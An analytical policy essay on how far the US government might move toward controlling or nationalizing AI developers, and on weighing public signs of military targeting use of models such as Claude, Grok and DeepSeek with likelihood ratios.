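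That openness may be ending. The requests Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. By contrast, CSET released its raw data on the 2020 contracts for others to check. If researchers find fewer AI notices in future, a count alone won't show whether the PLA is buying less or publishing less.

Maintenance contracts would be more informative than further tenders, because a unit has little reason to pay for repairs, updates or extra user accounts for a system it never installed. If a PLA command renewed such a contract for a DeepSeek-based targeting system, that would be much better evidence of use than many requests for prototypes. The renewal would be evidence of DeepSeek's own involvement only if DeepSeek, rather than a company like 100 Trust, were doing the maintenance.

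## From state direction to nationalization

The Pentagon used contracts to bring Claude and Grok into Maven, and the PLA can download DeepSeek's models, so neither military has had to own a developer to use its work. Even so, public ownership of American AI companies became a serious political proposal in 2026. Nationalization means the state takes ownership or full operational control of a company. Governments can also take many measures short of this, some of which give the state more control than a block of shares would.

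### Steps toward a state project

| Step | What the state gains | Does control move to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information | No |
| Review before release | Information and time to prepare | Only if the state can say no |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue for a product | Over the order of work, for a while |
| Licensing | A power to refuse | Yes, over whatever needs the license |
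| Public shareholding | Money, and perhaps votes | Usually very little |
| Government staff in charge | Daily decisions | Yes |
| Merger into one project | Pooled staff, chips and models | Yes, if officials set the goals |
| Ownership | Legal title and profits | Usually, though the old managers may stay |

Two deals from 2025 show that a government's control over a company can differ greatly from its share of ownership. The US government has more say at U.S. Steel, where it owns almost nothing, than at the chipmaker Intel, where it is one of the largest shareholders. In June it received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which brings in no profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. In August it took about 10% of Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

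Voluntary review can also become hard to distinguish from licensing, because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an official's request as an order.

### The Defense Production Act and its limits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It had seven titles, three of which remain in force.

| Title | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
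| I | Put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce materials | The government pays, and a company can usually reject an order for something it doesn't supply |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Expand production with loans, grants and purchases | Needs money from Congress |
| IV to VI | Control prices and wages, settle labor disputes, restrict credit | Lapsed by 1953 |
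| VII | Demand information from industry, shield voluntary agreements from antitrust law, review foreign investment | Gives no right to run a company |

Title I matters most for a developer's independence. It could probably give the Pentagon priority over other customers for an existing model. It is much less clear that Title I could make a company train a different model, or remove restrictions it has always placed on the product. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would have tested this, but he didn't carry out the threat.

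The Biden administration used the Act more modestly, to get information. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power to tell the government about the training, their security and their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The Act can also help developers. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster building, recommends using Title I to speed up production of data center components. A headline about the Act and AI could therefore be about electrical transformers, so the text of an order is far more informative than the name of the law.

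The lapse of Title II left the Act without a general power to seize property, but a few other laws allow seizure. Under a Cold War provision of the military draft law, the president can take over a plant whose owner refuses to give priority to certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote the provision with factories and mines in mind, and no court has decided whether model weights are an "article" or a research laboratory is a "facility". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, lets a president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so it would be a poor basis for taking over an American company.

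The Supreme Court set the main limit on acting without such a law in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, so little changed inside the mills. The Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority for the seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 but decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

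An order seizing an AI developer without statutory authority would be unlawful under the 1952 Supreme Court ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but the remedy might be less effective. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before returning them. In that time, the government could copy a developer's weights, and a court that ordered it to delete every copy on classified networks would struggle to verify that it had.

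The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair value for property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Buying a developer worth, say, $1 trillion would cost about 70% of what the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2027, and Congress would have to provide the money. The government would then own the weights, chips and buildings, but the researchers could still resign.

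### The railways and the Manhattan Project

The American railways went through most of these steps in under two years. In August 1916, Congress gave the president the power to take over transport systems in wartime. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railway companies set up a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily. Government agencies then attached priority tags to so many shipments that the tags no longer showed which should move first, and loaded cars piled up at the eastern ports. President Wilson took control of the railways at the end of December 1917. Shareholders kept their shares and received a guaranteed payment based on earlier profits, and the companies got their lines back in March 1920.

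The 1916 law was the first sign, but it was not very informative at the time because legislatures often pass emergency powers that nobody uses. The failure of voluntary coordination was a better sign. By the autumn of 1917, an observer could see that the companies' own board could not clear the ports and that the government needed them cleared.

People who want a state AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which began in 1939 with a government committee and a $6,000 grant. The work then became secret and moved to a larger civilian research agency, and the Army took charge in 1942. The government paid for huge new plants and hired private companies to run them, rather than taking over existing companies. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it stayed private. Its fee was a poor indicator of the work involved,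 and so were the prices of some AI licenses sold to the government in 2025.

The atomic program came closest to nationalization in 1946, after the United States had built and used atomic bombs. Partly because it wanted civilians in charge, Congress gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, and moved the program from the Army to a civilian commission.

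The comparison with AI is weak in one important respect, because no company sold atomic energy in 1942 and the government could build the industry from nothing. AI developers already have staff, data centers and hundreds of millions of customers. A government that wanted their capability would have to buy, borrow or take it, so the railways are the closer precedent.

### Forecasts and arguments

The best-known forecast is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence. He reasoned that the technology would decide military power, that startups could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that officials would see this once the models became impressive enough. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site, but thought the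 arrangement might look voluntary on paper, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. That makes the forecast hard to test, because a large enough defense contract could count as fulfilling it, though an observer could check whether the researchers had moved to a secure site.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task. It suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The government would have bought from these companies on a vast scale, but the commission did not ask Congress to take over any of them.

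In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would probably not buy the laboratories but would gradually tighten its control through many separate measures as new risks arose. Events in 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's, but it is also an easier account to fit, since almost any new rule can count as a step toward soft nationalization. Banks, for example, need licenses, undergo examinations and report to regulators, but few people would call them softly nationalized.

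Others have argued against a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would be a mistake. They were unsure whether a merger would improve security or ease the race with China. Their main worry was that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have no competing developers to check it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, and might sabotage or attack the project. Schmidt had run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, so they were unlikely to be objecting to military AI itself.

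Aschenbrenner trusts the usual checks on government, such as courts and elections, more than he trusts private boards. Forethought's researchers doubt that those checks would hold if one organization controlled every advanced model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to Forethought's view. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the public learned which uses were in dispute, and the Pentagon had to look for other suppliers. In a merged project, a refusal would be an internal disagreement among people with security clearances, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

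By the fall of 2026 the debate had moved beyond specialists. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Ackerman opens with Anthropic's view that regulators should block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and treats this as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. But Ackerman's larger point, that a company shouldn't set such a threshold for everyone else, doesn't depend on that reading. On the other side, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for more than a decade that innovators should not need the state's permission, an objection that applies to licensing as much as to state ownership.

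### What the government had done by December 2026

The White House compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission lacked the structure of a national project. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a November 2025 order to combine government data with the work of technology companies and universities. A month later, the White House named 24 participating companies, including OpenAI and Google. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI 'Genesis Mission'* (2025), some had signed memorandums, some already had projects with the Energy Department or its laboratories, and some had only expressed interest. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories as well as civilian ones, so a company's participation is weak evidence of either military or civilian work.

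**Review of unreleased models.** On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Public release may come much later. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump had put off signing a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

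The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from citing the section as authority to require a license, but it doesn't stop them from using another law.

Within two weeks the administration had gone further. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models from everyone because an online service can't easily tell which users are foreign. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend networks and run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers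 the administration had approved. OpenAI described this as temporary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies and agencies could use the latest models, a decision developers had previously made. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a White House official denied that the White House approved releases. But OpenAI had already said publicly that its customers needed approval. For at least a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system, although no law had established one.

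Military use is an unlikely explanation for these restrictions. Officials were worried that criminals or foreign states would use the models to break into networks, and they would have had the same worry if the military had never used AI models. The review is good evidence of access, because it gives the NSA an early look at models that are good at hacking, and the agency conducts espionage as well as defense. The order calls for limits on how the government may use what it receives, but nobody has published any. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research interferes more with developers' decisions, since it concerns what they study.

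A separate memorandum, also from June, deals directly with the military. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum also orders a new Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. It gives the state control over the copies of AI systems it runs, but not over the companies. It is still better evidence of military intentions than any of the ownership proposals, because a government that used AI only for paperwork would not need to revise its rules on autonomous weapons.

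**Public stakes.** On 5 June Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His stated reason was that a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Sam Altman then suggested that the leading companies each give the government 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). As of early December, no agreement to transfer shares appears to be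 public.

A 5% stake would not give the government voting control of OpenAI. It might influence officials more than it influences the company, because a government that profits from OpenAI's growth has a reason to treat it leniently. That could explain why a chief executive would offer shares voluntarily.

In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In late September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Trump called the accord "morally binding"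 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it, and the other members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves.

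Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems, according to Stan. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. The task force looks more military than its work so far because an intelligence chief chairs it and a Pentagon official is to collect the reports. It also involves the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and a group planning weapons would have little need for that official.

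### Precursors and their status

Steps that need only a company's consent are likely to come first, and those that need money or a new law last.

| Precursor | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by the government before release | In place since the summer of 2026 |
| Reporting of incidents to the government | The task force is designing a system |
| Officials choose a model's first customers | Happened in June 2026, under pressure rather than a licensing law |
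| A government shareholding | Proposed, with no public agreement |
| A priority order for a model or for a developer's computing power | Threatened once, none public |
| A license required by statute | None |
| Officials with authority inside a developer | None public |
| Researchers from several developers moved to one secure site | None public |
| A law authorizing a takeover, with money for compensation | None |

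If a model caused a disaster, Congress might pass a takeover law within weeks, without a shareholding or licensing stage first. Judging by the railways, a failure of voluntary coordination may be an early sign of a takeover. For AI, that might mean a developer releasing a model after officials had asked it to wait. The task force's answer and a report from the Pentagon's steering committee on the future of AI, both due early in 2027, should also help. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the deputy defense secretary to send the committee's report to Congress by 31 January, with the unclassified part made public.

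### Would a takeover be a sign of military use?

Governments take over companies for many reasons. In 2009 the US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors to save jobs, and sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Trump wants a stake in AI companies for the money. Ackerman wants public ownership because he thinks private owners are dangerous. Someone who feared mass unemployment might want public ownership so that the profits could support people who lost their jobs. In China, city governments have bought into AI companies largely to attract business.

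The following numbers are illustrative and start from a 20% estimate that the military uses a developer's models for targeting.

| Sign | Seen with targeting use | Seen without it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Treasury holds 5% of the developer | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The Pentagon runs the developer from a secure site | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 71% |

The absence of a Pentagon takeover would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%, because militaries rarely need to own their suppliers. DuPont made plutonium for the bomb as a private company. Grok was supporting targeting in Maven while its developer belonged to SpaceX, which the government did not own either. Anyone who waited for nationalization before concluding that frontier AI was being used in war would have missed its use in the war on Iran.

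If a takeover did happen, the choice of agency would be evidence of the government's purpose. Shares held by the Treasury would suggest revenue, control by a civilian regulator would suggest safety, and control by the Pentagon would suggest military use. Control by the Energy Department would be hard to interpret because it does both civilian and military work. The treatment of the company's ordinary customers might be stronger evidence. A government that wanted money or jobs would keep selling them subscriptions. Cutting them off and giving their computing power to a classified project would mean giving up billions of dollars a year, so the government would need a strong reason, such as building a weapon or containing a danger it believed only the state could handle.

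## Weighing several signs together: a test on events from 2024 to 2026

Analysts usually weigh several signs at once. By February 2026, when the press first reported that the American military had used Claude in an operation, Anthropic already had a partnership with Palantir, a model on classified networks and a Pentagon contract. Claude's history is the best-documented case, so it offers a test of how strongly each sign indicated military use when it appeared, and of how to combine the signs.

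### Claude's path to reported combat use

The table counts from 13 February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid on Venezuela. Each date is the day the sign became public.

| Public on | Sign | Time before the first report | What an observer could fairly conclude that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon | 15 months | The military could get Claude without a contract with Anthropic |
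| 7 November 2024 | Classified deployment, at level 6 | 15 months | Operational support was likely, targeting possible |
| 6 June 2025 | Announcement of Claude Gov | 8 months | Agencies were already using Claude for classified work |
| 14 July 2025 | CDAO award | 7 months | The Pentagon wanted to explore more uses |
| 13 February 2026 | First reported operational use | None | Operational support was fairly likely, with almost no evidence of targeting |
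| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms | 13 days after | The Pentagon valued Claude, but not necessarily for the uses in dispute |

The first announcement was the most useful. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) listed the planned uses, which included document review and helping officials make "more informed decisions in time-sensitive situations". The list is a fair description of operational support, the level of use the press later reported in Venezuela, but it gave observers little reason to predict targeting.

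The CDAO award added less evidence of military use than its $200 million ceiling suggested, because it paid for future prototypes. A sentence in Anthropic's announcement of the award was better evidence, because it described Claude as already "integrated into mission workflows on classified networks" through partners such as Palantir. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) had also described the models as already deployed. Companies exaggerate their sales, but these customers would have known if the claim was false.

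The dispute came too late to be a warning, but it brought out good evidence of how much the military relied on Claude. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* quotes a Pentagon official telling reporters that "we need them and we need them now". Officials would have had little reason to say this publicly if the talks had gone well.

The lead times in the table show how long each sign preceded the news of military use, not the use itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude through Palantir since November 2024, so the partnership announcement gave almost no advance warning of that use. Claude Gov was in use for about three months before Anthropic announced it. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign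 in Iran* (2026), which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting, says that Claude and Maven had become a daily tool over the previous year. An observer who waited for a press report of an operation would have learned of military use more than a year late.

### Grok, with the same award

xAI received the same kind of award on the same day in July 2025, but had no model on classified networks. The next table counts from 15 June 2026, when the government filed a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, that Grok was supporting targeting in Maven.

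| Public on | Sign | Time before the statement | What an observer could fairly conclude that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | CDAO award | 11 months | The Pentagon wanted to learn what Grok could do |
| 23 February 2026 | Agreement for classified systems | 16 weeks | The Pentagon wanted Grok there, perhaps to replace Claude |
| 1 May 2026 | Pentagon lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, for levels 6 and 7 | 6 weeks | Classified access was close or already in place |
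| 15 June 2026 | Sworn statement about Maven | None | The military was using Grok for targeting |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok joins GenAI.mil | 11 weeks after | Office use was about to grow |

Access to classified networks distinguished Claude from Grok. An observer who looked only at the awards would have given both models the same estimate for seven months, but in February 2026 the press linked only Claude to an operation. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems.

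It is unclear when Grok gained that access. In March, OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that, according to Pentagon officials, xAI and ChatGPT had been cleared for classified systems, but thezvi wrote that neither company's model was ready to run there yet. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's May announcements gave no dates for when the models would be available.

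Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* took Stanley's statement to mean that Grok was used in the strikes. If that use included the first four days of the war, Grok reached Maven within about a week of the news of its classified agreement, which is earlier than most of the other evidence suggests.

Grok reached the office portal last, so its path, like Claude's, did not lead from office work toward combat.

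Vincent reported that by September 2026, people working on Maven had used ChatGPT as well as Grok. Seven months after the awards, one of the four developers had a model with reported operational use, and after fourteen months, three did. The awards therefore look like a poor predictor over the shorter period and a much better one over the longer. But the Pentagon probably brought in ChatGPT and Grok at that time because it was removing Claude, and nobody could have predicted that removal from the awards. A forecast based on a sign needs a deadline, because given enough time almost any award will seem to have predicted something.

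### Signs that depend on each other

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent, meaning that among cases with targeting use, one sign makes the other no more likely, and the same is true among cases without it. The earlier illustrative example started from a 20% estimate of targeting use, or odds of 0.25. A general contract had a ratio of 1.4, and engineers working alongside a targeting staff had a ratio of 8. If the two signs were independent, the new odds would be:

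0.25 × 1.4 × 8 = 2.8, or a probability of about 74%

But suppose the Pentagon never lets a developer's engineers join a targeting staff without a contract. The engineers' presence then implies a contract, so finding the contract as well leaves the estimate at 67%.

The analyst reaches the same 67% by considering the contract first, which raises the estimate to 25%. Among developers with a contract, engineers appear in 0.80/0.95, or 84%, of cases with targeting use and in 0.10/0.70, or 14%, of cases without it. The likelihood ratio for engineers is therefore 5.9 instead of 8, which raises the estimate from 25% to 67%.

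Approval for classified networks would work the same way if it always required a contract. If approval had a ratio of 8, approval and a contract together would still have a ratio of 8, not 11. The two signs were less tightly linked for Claude, because it reached a Secret network through Palantir eight months before Anthropic received its own award from CDAO.

Even so, many of those signs had a common cause. Anthropic says in its complaint that in 2023 it began building the partnerships and approvals needed for government work. Its later partnership, special government models, security clearance, cloud approval and CDAO award all followed from that effort. If each of the five had a ratio of 2, multiplying them would raise a 20% estimate to 89%. But if the five always appeared together once a company decided to seek government customers, they would count as a single ratio of 2 and raise the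 estimate to only 33%. The right figure for Claude is probably in between, because a company can seek government customers and still fail to get approval or an award.

News reports also depend on each other. Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) and OPB all repeated the Wall Street Journal's story. None of them added evidence that the military had used Claude in the raid.

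Court papers can have the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when the appeals court described Anthropic's questions about the raid, it cited media reports that Anthropic had put into the record. Anthropic's complaint cites a New York Times article for the claim that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. An analyst who counted both the newspaper and the court paper would count the same evidence twice.

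Emil Michael's risk assessment is more independent. According to Bot Mutiny, he cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael could know whether that use had happened, although he was also building a case against the company.

Sometimes one sign makes another stronger, as Trump's ban did for the reports that Central Command was still using Claude in Iran.

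### What each country would reveal

American military use of AI often becomes public through lawsuits, Congress and public records requests. According to CSIS, the government and its contractors also share more about Maven than they used to, including video demonstrations. Evidence from China comes largely from tenders, which the PLA can take offline. The same amount of military use would therefore leave more public evidence in the United States than in China.

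Suppose ten military units in each country use frontier models for targeting. The numbers are illustrative. In the last column, an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that there are ten such units or none, then finds no public case.

| Country | Chance that each case becomes public | Cases an observer would expect to see | Chance of seeing none | Estimate of heavy use after seeing none |
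|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 4 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| China | 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 37% |

Finding no known cases would nearly rule out heavy use in the United States but would lower the estimate for China only from 50% to 37%. Even that drop may be too large, because the ten Chinese cases would not be independent. If a single secrecy rule covered all of them, finding nothing would leave the estimate at 50%.

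To correct for this bias, an analyst should ask what evidence heavy use would produce in each country. In the United States, heavy use for targeting would probably produce leaks, sworn statements and officials boasting at conferences about speed, and all of these have appeared. In China, it might produce a few vaguely worded tenders, papers by researchers in operational units and perhaps a display on state television. China's public record contains research papers and requests for prototypes, which would be unsurprising whether targeting use was heavy or rare. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the United States uses frontier models for targeting, but not that China uses them less.

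For small, unclassified purchases, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The PLA advertises many of these online, while the main American spending site doesn't have to list "other transaction" agreements. A comparison based on procurement notices could therefore make China's office use look greater than America's.

The amount of public information about military use also differs between American developers. Google has had no public court fight with the Pentagon like Anthropic's, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's agreement for classified networks. So the lack of public evidence that the military uses Gemini for targeting is weaker evidence against such use than the same lack of evidence about Claude would have been.

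### The cases still needed

Claude's history is a single case, so it can't show how often the same signs appear without use in targeting, which matters most for their strength as evidence. Claude also became a test case because the press reported its use in combat, and anyone who looks back from a known outcome will find signs that seemed to lead to it.

These signs may sometimes produce false alarms. In 2024, according to Anthropic's complaint, the company worked with the Energy Department to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. An observer who knew only that the model was there could have mistaken the test for operational use. Microsoft installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies six months before the Claude partnership, but there appears to be no comparable public report of that system's use in a military operation. The installation could have been a false alarm,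 or any such use could have been kept secret.

Measuring the rate would take many more cases. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a sign appears in fewer than 10% of cases without targeting use, an analyst would need 29 such cases, even if the sign appeared in none of them. This is because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just under 0.05. There may not be 29 frontier developers in the world, so the analyst would have to include other suppliers, such as cloud and satellite-imagery companies, which are imperfect comparisons.

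The most useful cases to add would be models that the military approved for classified work but then rejected or used only for office work. The test also needs cases where the military used a model for targeting with no earlier public sign, because they would show how often an observer misses such use. These cases are most likely to involve open-weight models.

Choosing the cases before anyone knows the outcome would be best. The eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcements are a ready-made group, although some of them mainly supply chips or cloud services. An analyst could record an estimate for each model developer now and check it in a few years. Reflection would be an especially good test because, unlike OpenAI, Google and xAI, it did not receive one of the 2025 awards. To tell a false alarm from a use that stayed secret, the analyst would still need evidence of what the military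 did with each model, such as an inspector general's report or declassified records.
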